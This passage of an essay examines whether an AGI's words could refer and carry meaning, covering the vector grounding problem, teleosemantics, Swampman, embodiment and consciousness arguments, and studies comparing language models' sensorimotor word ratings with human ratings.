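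Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that he controls with his brainwaves and uses to read and send text. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that he has joined the speech community and can refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation need not prevent reference, but it doesn't remove the doubt about intentions. Readers may credit Izzy with reference because he is a human who wants to get out.

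Reference is also very easy on this account. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and nobody would say he has much grasp of who Peano was. The AGI, by contrast, could explain Peano's work as well as a historian of logic, and with a camera it could probably tell elms from beeches well enough for other people to defer to it. But whether all this knowledge is about anything remains an open question.

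### Five kinds of grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, restates Harnad's problem for systems that compute with vectors. The paper, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared in its final form in February 2026, asks whether the internal states and outputs of such systems can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that researchers have used the word "grounding" for five different connections.

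| Grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and representations from the senses or movement | "Dog" and a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | A representation and other representations of the same kind | "Dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are saying to each other | Checking that both mean the same dog |
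| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database entry on dogs |

They consider referential grounding the central kind because the other kinds connect representations only to more representations. Linking "dog" to "pet" or to a database entry doesn't settle what "pet" or the entry is about. Two speakers can agree on how to use a word only if their own thoughts already have content. Even a stored image, which was part of Harnad's solution, needs something to make it an image of a dog. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind.

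Sensorimotor grounding can also mean direct contact between a sensor and the world, which the argument about links between representations does not rule out. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), the final version of the article recognises this second sense but holds that direct contact is not necessary either.

### How training could give a state its function

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions for referential grounding. The first is that an internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. This condition is not enough on its own, because every effect carries information about its causes, but most effects do not represent anything. It also does not account for the fact that representations can be wrong.

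The second condition, a history of selection, makes error possible. Biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. A heart that fails to pump is failing at its function. Similarly, some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they did. When an optical illusion activates these neurons, they represent an edge that is not there. Theories that explain meaning through such functions are called teleosemantic.

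A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, just as most people's thoughts about quarks depend on what others have told them. The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and whether a prediction succeeds depends on text. Their main argument therefore concerns the later stage, when developers train the model on which answers people prefer.

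They illustrate it with a method called direct preference optimization. Judges see two answers to a question and choose the more accurate one. If *a* is the answer they chose, *b* the one they rejected, *p* the model's current probability for an answer and *p*₀ its probability before this stage, the error is

error = −log σ(β[log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β determines how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney". At the start *p* equals *p*₀ for both answers, so the error is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", the error falls to about 0.22 when β is 1.

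Over many such questions, training strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts. The states can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong, because a false answer is a failure to perform the function, much as an optical illusion is a failure of vision. One objection is that fine-tuning is too marginal to make such a difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that it only has to supply a standard of correctness that depends on the world, not explain why models are so capable.

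But the formula contains only the judges' choice, so it would have rewarded "Sydney" if they had believed that Sydney was the capital. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) similarly argues that the internal states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. A defender can answer that the judges believe Canberra is the capital because it is, but this only re-establishes a causal connection, which was never in doubt. Training follows the judges' beliefs where these differ from the facts, so the objection is serious for answers that only people have scored. It is weaker when a program rewards the model for code that runs, since nobody's opinion of the code affects the result. This kind of training covers programming and mathematics much better than it covers topics such as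 elms.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. They limit this claim to narrow domains such as board games, where researchers have found internal states that track the positions of the pieces.

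### Why images and bodies are not enough

Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, if fine-tuning on text can produce referential grounding, a model does not need a camera or robot body for it. They argue that adding one is not sufficient either, because a new source of input does not by itself give any internal state the function of tracking the world.

One of their examples is SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and other software carries them out. The developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Connecting the model to the robot changed neither its weights nor their history, so the robot's arm adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. But when developers train a single model to turn images and instructions into movements, some of its states persist because they help the robot succeed. Coelho Mollo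 and Millière's Brains Blog post (2026) gives Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series of the company Physical Intelligence as current examples of such models. So the theory allows a body to contribute to grounding, as long as the system learns from using it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's treatment of images is less convincing. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match photographs with their captions. They doubt that it achieves referential grounding, because its training rewarded only correct matches. But a language model's pretraining rewards only correct predictions, and they accept that it may sometimes select for states that track the situation the text describes. Tracking whether a photograph shows a dog seems just as useful for matching it with a caption. Either CLIP has a better claim to grounding than they allow, or the argument from pretraining is weaker than they suggest.

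### Swampman and a model with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that it could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and could not mean what he meant by "house", because it had never learned the word.

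Many people find this hard to believe, and the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* calls the case a potential counterexample to teleosemantic theories that trace every purpose back to natural selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* accepts the consequence. In its example, developers train a model, M₁, in the usual way, while an untrained model, M₂, happens to get exactly the same weights when its starting weights are set at random. M₂ would give the same answers as M₁, but none of its states would refer to anything. Without a history of selection, it would also have no objective basis for counting some of its answers as correct and others as mistakes. Even a short period of further training could give it referential grounding, though.

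The case for reference is much stronger for an AGI with copied weights than for M₂. The copied weights have the values they do because training produced the originals, just as a newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Developers routinely run many copies of a model, so if copying destroyed reference, hardly anyone would ever have used a model whose words refer.

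Other ways of building an AGI are less clear cases. If developers train an AGI only to reproduce another model's answers, its words still have a history that leads through that model to people and the world, so Mandelkern and Linzen's argument applies. But its internal states persisted because they helped it match the other model, so a critic could say their function is to track that model's answers rather than the facts. If engineers average the weights of two trained models, training never selected the resulting combination, although the engineers may keep it because it works well, which is a weak form of selection.

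No test of their answers or internal states could tell M₁ and M₂ apart. Only a record of how each model came to exist could do that. This is acceptable for reference, since the models on Earth and Twin Earth are just as hard to tell apart, but it is much harder to accept for grasp. M₂ can explain why a kitten will grow into a cat, and it does so by exactly the same steps as M₁. If M₁ grasps the word and M₂ does not, grasp makes no difference to anything either model does.

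It seems better to treat reference and grasp as separate questions, with history determining what a system's words refer to and its internal organisation determining how well it grasps them. Some philosophers make this separation when they distinguish the content that Putnam's two women share from the content that differs between them. An externalist can object that M₂ has nothing to grasp, because its words are not yet about anything. But an AGI produced by any normal kind of training does have a past, so for such a system the dispute is mostly about what "grasp" should cover.

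### Reference without understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything. Neurons that detect edges represent edges without understanding them, and the same may be true of a model's internal states. In their blog post, they add that the content of these states might not match human concepts, since the states developed under very different pressures. An AGI could then refer to things in the world without categorizing them as people do.

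Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the post, calls the question misconceived because it assumes that causal and functional relations can explain meaning. He writes that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that correlation is only their first condition. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, agrees with Stegemann and gives an example that answers this reply. He describes an ordinary industrial controller, the kind that might hold an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune its internal states to guide successful behaviour, which looks very like a history of selection. If those states refer to the oven's temperature, then reference helps explain why the controller works, but nobody would say that the controller understands heat.

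So referential grounding is not sufficient for understanding. Stegemann goes further and concludes that machines cannot understand meaning however elaborate their causal connections are, because no causal description exhausts understanding. The controller example does not support that conclusion, because a controller has one or two internal quantities and can do one thing with them, whereas an AGI could reason about heat, explain it and notice when a question about it makes no sense. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system may not need internal states directed at the world to understand. If referential grounding is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding, we could know whether an AGI's words refer and still not know whether it understands them.

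### Referential profiles

Rhee's June 2026 paper proposes replacing the simple question of whether a word refers. Rhee accepts that a word can inherit reference through its history, but thinks this account is too thin because it treats reference as a link between one expression and one object. People cannot inspect a speaker's private thoughts, so they judge that she is talking about Paris by noticing that she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the subject later.

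Rhee calls the structure behind these abilities a referential profile. It includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, lines of inference, feelings, social uses and habits of correction, which together let a word or a whole conversation refer to a particular thing or situation. A system can have some of these and lack others, so whether it refers need not have a yes-or-no answer. Rhee holds that language models do not refer as people do but may have a derivative form of reference. People's dealings with the world leave patterns in language, and training turns these patterns into stable numerical relations that affect what the model writes. These relations are spread over many numbers and overlap with those for other words, and the context determines which of them the model uses.

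As an account of reference, this has trouble explaining why Luke's message is about Peano and not Gödel, since Luke has hardly any profile for Peano. A profile seems closer to what people mean by grasp, which does come in degrees. A botanist grasps "elm" better than someone who knows only that elms are trees, although both use the word for the same trees.

An AGI could have the descriptions, inferences, social uses and readiness to accept correction, possibly to a greater degree than any person. If it had learned only from text, it would have no perceptions of Paris or memories of being there. Many people who have never visited France lack those too, but they have seen other cities.

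## The view that meaning needs a body or conscious experience

An AGI trained only on text has never seen or walked around a city, which could matter for two separate reasons. People may build their concepts out of perception and action, in which case a system that lacks these will have different or incomplete concepts. Or it may be that nothing can mean anything to a system without phenomenal experience.

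The claim that meaning needs a body is different from the claim that it needs conscious experience, but the two are easy to confuse because people usually have experiences when they perceive and act. A robot might see and handle hammers without feeling anything, and so meet only the requirement for a body. A conscious mind might conceivably think without ever having had senses, and so meet only the requirement for experience.

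### Concepts built from perception and action

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a theory of concepts called perceptual symbol systems. He opposed the older view that the mind thinks in amodal symbols, meaning symbols that do not belong to any of the senses. An amodal symbol for a lamp resembles a lamp no more than the word "lamp" does.

On Barsalou's theory, a person who sees and uses hammers stores fragments of those perceptions, such as the shape of the head, the weight in her hand and the sound of the blow. When she later thinks of a hammer, her brain partly re-enacts the states it was in when she saw and used one. The fragments it reactivates depend on the situation. Hanging a picture might bring back the swing of the arm, while packing a toolbox might bring back the weight.

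Abstract concepts such as truth are harder to explain this way because people can't see or hold them. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) describes the theory's explanation of truth. Someone who hears that there is a cup on the table simulates a cup on a table, looks, and notices that what they see matches the simulation. Noticing the match is also an experience, and according to the theory, people re-enact it when they think about truth. Other researchers think people also build abstract concepts from emotions and social experience.

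Brain imaging offers some support for this view. When people understand the word "kick", some of the same brain areas are active as when they kick something. But they might understand the word first and imagine the movement afterwards, in which case the activity would be a result of understanding and not part of it.

In a well-known experiment, people read sentences about something moving towards or away from them and responded by moving a hand in one of those directions. The direction in the sentence affected how quickly they responded, even for sentences such as "she told you the story", in which nothing physical moves. A later, stringent replication by a group that included the original researchers did not find the effect. The group said this didn't count against the idea that concepts are grounded in perception and action, and other researchers attributed the failure to small differences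 between the experiments.

Friedrich and colleagues sympathise with the research but think it has stalled. Researchers use several names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They have also cited the hand-movement effect in support of three rival theories. A result cannot help anyone choose between rival theories if it supports all of them and its failure to replicate counts against none of them.

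Their remedy is a "minimalist account" that keeps only two mechanisms. One is simulation, in which a person reactivates states she was in when she experienced something. The other is metaphoric mapping, in which she uses a simulation of something concrete to think about something abstract, as when people describe sadness as feeling "down" or love as a journey. Until there is better evidence, they leave out the details that existing theories disagree about.

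This makes the theory easier to defend, but it does not show that every concept needs simulation. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the most widely accepted position today is that people use both simulations and amodal representations. If people do some of their thinking with amodal representations, an AGI might too.

The claims about bodies and experience also merge easily in their discussion of language models. They write that a model has no idea what "red" means beyond its place among words such as "apple", "sunrise" and "wine", whereas for a person the colour of an apple is the experience of red. But simulation is the reactivation of an earlier state, and a machine with a camera could do something similar. Whether the machine would experience anything is a separate question, which research on simulation in people does not answer.

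### What speakers want

Lake and Murphy argue in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* that words express desires, goals and beliefs, which the statistics of text capture poorly. For example, a person at dinner who says "I was hoping for a butter knife" wants a certain kind of knife and chooses her words to get one. Text often doesn't record what people wanted or why.

Their paper, which appeared in 2021, asks whether language models represent words as people do, and not whether the models have any meaning at all. On their account, a word points to a concept within a person's wider knowledge of the world. They list five things that the representation of a word should help someone to do:

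- describe what she perceives, or understand such a description
- choose words that fit her desires, goals or plans
- respond properly to instructions and requests
- produce and understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- change her beliefs because of what someone tells her

Lake and Murphy found that word vectors predicted people's judgments of similarity fairly well, but they thought the systems of the time fell short on all five. In one informal test, they gave new pictures to an image-captioning program trained on about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas. It described these objects well, and correctly captioned a picture of two cats lying in a suitcase. But it described a picture of a car with its bonnet open as showing a suitcase on top of the car.

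They also collected photographs of animals, such as frogs and monkeys, sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers. An object-recognition network, which had identified ordinary umbrellas perfectly, ranked 1,000 possible labels for each picture. Its median rank for "umbrella" was 181 and its best was 42. For some pictures it ranked labels such as "volcano" and "stove" higher than "umbrella". It had apparently learned what umbrellas look like but not what they are for.

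These results are now weak evidence about what machines can do. The captioning program used a design from 2015, and the language models that Lake and Murphy examined most closely were GPT-2 and BERT. Their complaint that text models have no connection to perception doesn't apply to today's multimodal models, and they expected that combining language with vision would help. They also warned that pictures don't directly show functions or goals. That still applies to training on captioned photographs, but less to training that rewards a system for completing a task, because success often depends on knowing what things are for. An AGI would, by assumption, know why a frog might hold a leaf over its head.

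The point about desires has held up better, though it no longer clearly counts against machines. Lake and Murphy's example of a sentence that expresses a goal is "I need a flight from New York to Miami." An AI assistant might now write this to an airline because it is trying to book the flight, and that goal would help explain its choice of words. But the goal would come from a customer, and the assistant may not care whether anyone gets to Miami. Training can produce a desire if a desire is a state that steers behaviour towards some outcome, but if a desire has to be felt, the objection becomes one about conscious experience.

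### Thinking without senses

Even if all human concepts came from perception, it would not follow that every possible thinker's concepts must come from it too. Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that they need not. He imagines "pure thinkers", beings that can think but have never had any senses or even mental images. They resemble the floating man imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence in mid-air, sees nothing, and cannot feel his limbs touch each other, yet he would still affirm that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, he has senses, but he isn't using them.

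Chalmers starts with a pure thinker, one without senses, that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be a discovery that all thinking depends on sensing. He considers several theories that might establish this, including the view that perception makes up part of every concept. He judges that the evidence supports only weaker versions, on which perception makes up part of some concepts, such as "red", but not of "two". He adds that even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

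Being able to conceive of something is not strong evidence that it is possible. Before the discovery that water is H₂O, people could imagine water that contained no hydrogen, and Chalmers admits that someone might still discover a hidden link between thought and sensing. His argument mainly shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that a system without senses cannot think at all, who then has to explain what such a system would lack that arithmetic requires.

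He also accepts that pure thinkers would have serious limits. They could think about numbers, causes, truth and themselves. But they would have at best a partial grasp of "red", "painful" and "loud", and perhaps of "walking" and "dancing". They might understand space only as a mathematical structure, and they would have no connection to particular people such as Barack Obama, or to substances such as water.

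Language would remove some of these limits. A pure thinker that could also exchange text could read about Obama and then think about him, because the name's history leads back to him, as with "Peano". But it would still not fully grasp "red". Chalmers compares it to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision, but many philosophers think she learns something new when she leaves and sees red.

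Chalmers suggests that if Mary were an ideal reasoner, seeing red might not enable her to answer any new questions. He similarly expects that a powerful text-only language model would do about as well as a multimodal one on text questions if it received all the information in the other model's pictures as text. The versions of GPT-4 with and without image input got equal or very similar scores on most standardised exams, which fits this expectation, although few exam questions are about what things look like.

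It is also unclear why training on images should give a model sensory concepts when training on descriptions of them does not. The human brain processes pictures and sentences very differently, but a multimodal model processes them in much the same way. Chalmers considers three possibilities: neither text-only nor multimodal models can have sensory concepts, both can, or only multimodal models can because images play a different role in them. He leaves the question open but leans towards thinking that both can, at least when the text-only model processes text versions of image files.

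### What Helen Keller's case can show

Helen Keller, born in 1880, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. She learned language as a child from her teacher, Anne Sullivan, who spelled words into her hand. Keller later earned a university degree and wrote books. In the best-known episode, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under running water and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller realised that the movements in her palm were a name for what she was feeling.

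Chalmers does not use Helen Keller's case to argue that someone can learn a language without perceiving what its words are about. He points out that she had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and was not deaf or blind from birth. He knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think. Marco Masi, an independent researcher who holds that meaning requires experience, cites Keller in support of that view. He thinks people who cannot see understand visual words indirectly, because touch, hearing and other conscious experiences make up for the missing visual experience.

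Keller's case shows that no single sense is essential, and that a person can learn a great deal about sights and sounds from other people's words, as research on what blind people know about colour also suggests. This counts against a very strict version of the claim about bodies, on which a person must have seen something to understand any word for how it looks. But Keller had other senses, so her case doesn't show how a system with none would do. The running water gave her both contact with water and the feeling of it, so we can't tell from her case which of the two made the word meaningful. An AGI trained only on text would have learned "water" without either.

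### Experience as the source of meaning

In the early 1990s, about a decade after the Chinese Room, Searle gave one argument that meaning requires consciousness. He concluded that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious, and he called this the connection principle.

The argument starts from what Searle called aspectual shape, the fact that a person always thinks of a thing in some particular way. Someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, even though the same substance would satisfy both desires. Searle claimed that how things seem to her determines which she wants, and that no outside description of her behaviour or neurons could fully settle it. But people also have beliefs they are not thinking about. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Searle thought that while she sleeps, this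 belief is only a state of her brain, and that it counts as a belief about Paris because it can produce a conscious thought about Paris when she wakes.

If Searle was right, an AGI that could never be conscious would have no beliefs or meanings of its own, however well organised it was inside. The weak step in his argument is the claim that only consciousness could settle the aspect under which someone thinks of a thing, such as water or H₂O. A woman who wants water but has never heard of H₂O will go to a tap and will be puzzled by a bottle labelled "H₂O". A defender of conceptual role can distinguish a desire for water from a desire for H₂O by the different parts the concepts play in reasoning. Searle could reply that a different interpretation might also fit everything she does, but he would have to show that it fits her whole pattern of reasoning too.

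The principle also conflicts with the common view that edge-detecting neurons represent edges, since these neurons never produce a conscious thought about what they are doing. Searle accepted that, on his principle, these neurons represent nothing, and that such processes are just physiology that we find convenient to describe as if it had meaning.

Other philosophers have since developed a broader research programme on phenomenal intentionality. "Intentionality" is the philosophical term for being about something, and the programme's central idea is that experience is its basic source. In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson asked readers to imagine a brain in a vat whose experience exactly matches an ordinary person's throughout its life. When the person seems to see a red ball on a table, so does the brain. Its experience presents the world as containing a red ball, even though there is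 no ball and the brain has never had causal contact with one. Horgan and Tienson concluded that experience alone is enough for some kinds of thought to have content.

This approach offers an answer to the problem of intrinsic meaning. An experience of a red ball does not need anyone else to interpret it, unlike the words in a book. But thoughts about justice or prime numbers have no obvious look or feel, so many supporters also hold that thinking and understanding involve their own kind of experience. In Galen Strawson's example, a Frenchman and an Englishman who each know only their own language listen to the same news in French. They hear the same sounds, but the Frenchman's experience is different because he understands them. Sceptics answer that the difference may come from what he notices, imagines or feels as he listens.

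Even if Horgan and Tienson are right about the brain in the vat, they have shown only that experience can give a state meaning, and something else might too. To rule out meaning in an AGI without experience, the programme's supporters have to add that every other state gets its meaning from experience. Many of a person's beliefs are unconscious at any moment, so supporters also have to explain how those beliefs have content. On one proposal, these beliefs have content because an ideal interpreter would assign it to them. An interpreter could assign content to an AGI's states too, but those states would then have only derived meaning, as Searle and Harnad said of computers.

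### Why a robot body might not be enough

*Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (Masi, 2024; final version May 2026) applies the claim about experience to robots. Masi agrees with Harnad that text alone does not ground words, but thinks Harnad did not go far enough, because he treated grounding and consciousness as separate problems. A robot's cameras and touch sensors would add a second dictionary, made of pixels and measurements, to the one made of words. Unless the robot experienced what the sensors recorded, it would only have more numbers to relate to one another. Masi argues that a body may be necessary for understanding the world but is not sufficient.

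Masi's argument resembles Searle's reply that sense organs supply "just more Chinese", and it has the same difficulty. Signals from a person's eyes also reach her brain as patterns of electrical activity, but this does not show that they are meaningless. Masi answers that the person also has an experience. He holds that to understand something is to be conscious of it, and that sensing a meaning is itself an experience, even when the thought is about freedom or a number.

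Masi supports this with Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India. In a 2011 study, children aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth gained their sight, and at first struggled to pick out by sight objects they had known only by touch. Their performance improved within days. Masi concludes that meaning arises when people connect different kinds of experience. The study is good evidence that people have to learn the connection between sight and touch. It doesn't show that this learning has to involve conscious experience, since a robot with a new camera would also have to learn which images go with which shapes.

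There is also evidence that people process meaning unconsciously. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can correctly identify objects that they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. Masi replies that they may be aware of the objects in some way that they cannot remember or report. That is possible, but it weakens his position, because if people can have experiences without noticing them, nobody can be confident that a machine has none.

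*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) defends the opposite conclusion. It distinguishes structural meaning, which consists of relations between concepts and the contexts in which they apply, from conscious access to that meaning. Its example is the mathematical concept of a group. Once mathematicians had defined it, groups had many properties that nobody had thought of yet. That structure existed whether or not anyone was experiencing it, and the paper argues that a language model can work with structures of this kind without being conscious.

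The example shows that a structure of meaning need not depend on anyone's current experience, but it doesn't show that whatever contains the structure understands it. A printed algebra textbook contains the definition of a group but doesn't understand it. They answer that models are sensitive to the structure and don't just store it. This claim is about how models work inside, so it needs the same kind of evidence as conceptual role semantics.

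They also misjudge Searle's argument. They agree with him that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, because they think its rulebook is too primitive to model what the words mean. But the rulebook can contain any program, including a modern language model. If understanding depends only on structure, they should say that the room with such a rulebook does understand Chinese, even though the man in it still feels he understands nothing.

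### What each claim predicts for an AGI

If concepts depend on perception and action, an AGI trained only on text would understand some concepts less fully than humans do. It might grasp "prime number" as well as anyone but "heavy" less well. Some kinds of richer training could close these gaps, but others would not. For example, none of the inputs to Google DeepMind's recent robotics model would convey the weight of a hammer. Under Barsalou's theory, the AGI would also have to reuse some of the internal states it had when it saw and used hammers whenever it reasoned about them. Researchers could investigate this claim by looking for such reuse inside the system, even if the AGI's answers were perfect.

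If meaning depends on experience, nobody knows what training would help. Developers can reward a system for correct answers, successful actions or even convincing descriptions of pain, but they do not know how to reward it for feeling something. The system might still become conscious as a side effect of other training. Chalmers thinks consciousness would not require a body. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), he says a thinker without senses could in principle have limited conscious thought. He also recommends building systems that combine perception, language and action in virtual worlds as one step towards conscious AI.

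Behaviour would not settle whether an AGI has experiences, because one that had read billions of human descriptions of experience could talk about its own feelings whether or not it had any. Masi partly disagrees, because he expects a machine without experience to eventually make a glaringly irrational mistake that no conscious being would make. One of his examples is a chatbot that counted four American states beginning with K by listing Kansas and Kentucky twice, though he accepts that such failures do not prove a lack of consciousness. He also distinguishes a "functional AGI", whose behaviour nobody could tell from a person's, from a "phenomenal AGI", which has experiences. If a functional AGI is possible, it need not make any mistakes that reveal a lack of experience.

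Interpreting evidence from inside the system would require a theory of consciousness. A global workspace, an arrangement that makes information available to many processes at once, would be evidence of experience only for people who think that such an arrangement produces it. So someone who believes that meaning requires experience would have to show that an AGI is not conscious before concluding that it understands nothing. She could not show this by pointing out that it learned from text or has no body.

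## How machine concepts compare with human ones

Researchers can test whether a model trained only on text differs from people more on words tied to perception and action, such as "heavy" and "kick", than on abstract words such as "justice". They ask people and models the same questions about the same words and measure how closely the answers agree. This does not require knowing whether the model has experiences. Agreement would not show that the words mean anything to the model, but it is evidence about whether its concepts have the same content and organisation as human ones.

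### Ratings by sense and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by four large language models. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words on general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting they are and how easy they are to picture. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with each of five body parts.

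The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When they asked ChatGPT how strongly it experienced things through its senses or movements, it replied that it had no body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience them instead. The answers therefore show how well a model can report on human experience, which it might learn to do from text without having any experience itself.

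For each property and model, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than two people's ratings match each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were a worse match.

| Properties | All four models | GPT-4 | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general properties | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
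| Six senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Five kinds of movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Theories of grounded cognition predict this decline from general properties to movement. But GPT-4 did much better than the totals suggest. Its ratings for vision, touch, and hand and arm movements were closer to a typical person's ratings than individual people's ratings were to each other.

This benchmark is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with their own errors, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. Ratings that matched the shared opinion exactly would then correlate with each person's at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that has learned from millions of writers may come close to that shared opinion, so it can beat the benchmark without having concepts like any particular person's. Its failures are more informative, and small samples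 are unlikely to explain them. The researchers had only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement, compared with 22,730 for each general property, but smaller samples make a shortfall harder to detect.

Representational similarity analysis, which compares the whole pattern of similarities among words, gave slightly different results. The two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the general properties (the correlation was about 0.02 lower), but less well on movement (about 0.21 lower). For the two Google models, the correlation was more than 0.2 lower on both the senses and movement than on the general properties.

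Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movement, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. People also agree less about movement. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) asked students to rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. One student's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses but about 0.5 for actions. This disagreement would lower any model's raw correlation with human ratings of movement, but it cannot explain the counts in the table, which already allow for it. Trott and Bergen also found that people who rate an isolated word mostly have its dominant meaning in mind, so a rating for "table" describes furniture rather than a table of data. When GPT-4 was given the sentences, its ratings aligned "reasonably well" with people's.

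The ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from May and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, especially since GPT-4's ratings were already much closer to human ratings than GPT-3.5's were.

### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues compared them to look for an effect of visual training. They first correlated people's ratings on each property with their ratings for vision. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy something is to picture and almost zero for taste. If images helped, GPT-4 and Gemini should have improved most over the text-only models on the properties most correlated with vision.

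The strength of the link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and about 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people and models can both learn about shape by looking.

A general improvement in ability would not obviously produce this pattern, so the result is some evidence that images help. But the models in each pair also differ in other ways, and their developers have published little about the training. Part of the pattern may also reflect how much room there was to improve. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness already correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4 raised this only to 0.93. GPT-4 also came much closer to people than GPT-3.5 did on taste, an improvement that images can hardly explain.

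The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their conclusion that models still struggle with the senses and movement. DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so a model apparently does not need images to reach GPT-4's level, which further weakens the case for images.

Training on video did not produce an obvious advantage either. Gemini's training included video, but the model did not match people on any of the eleven senses and kinds of movement. However, this was an early version of Gemini, and watching someone throw a ball is different from throwing one. Training models to control robots would better test whether action matters, but none of the models in this comparison had learned to control a body.

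In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) suggest comparing separate models of language, vision and sound to measure how much each adds to predictions of human behaviour. They also ask how far language and the senses can be separated, since language may already carry a lot of sensory information. If it does, a text-trained model could encode far more about how things look and feel than its ratings indicate.

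### Training a model on human ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, reduced the gap without adding images or giving the model a body. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, on human ratings of 2,358 words. One copy learned from English ratings for all the senses and kinds of movement, and another from Dutch ratings for the senses only. They then tested both on 1,572 other words. The table gives the correlation between each model's pattern of similarities and the human pattern.

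| Training | English words | Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

Training on Dutch ratings also raised the match for movement from 0.105 to 0.345, although the Dutch data contained no ratings of movement. A third copy, trained on multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, improved much less, reaching only 0.140 for movement.

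The improvement could mean that fine-tuning brought out knowledge the model already had, taught it something new about the world, or made it better at rating. The test words did not appear in the fine-tuning data in either language, so the model could not have memorised their ratings. It must already have had some of the necessary information, because learning how people rate "apple" does not teach a model how they would rate "harp" unless it can already relate harps to other things in its training.

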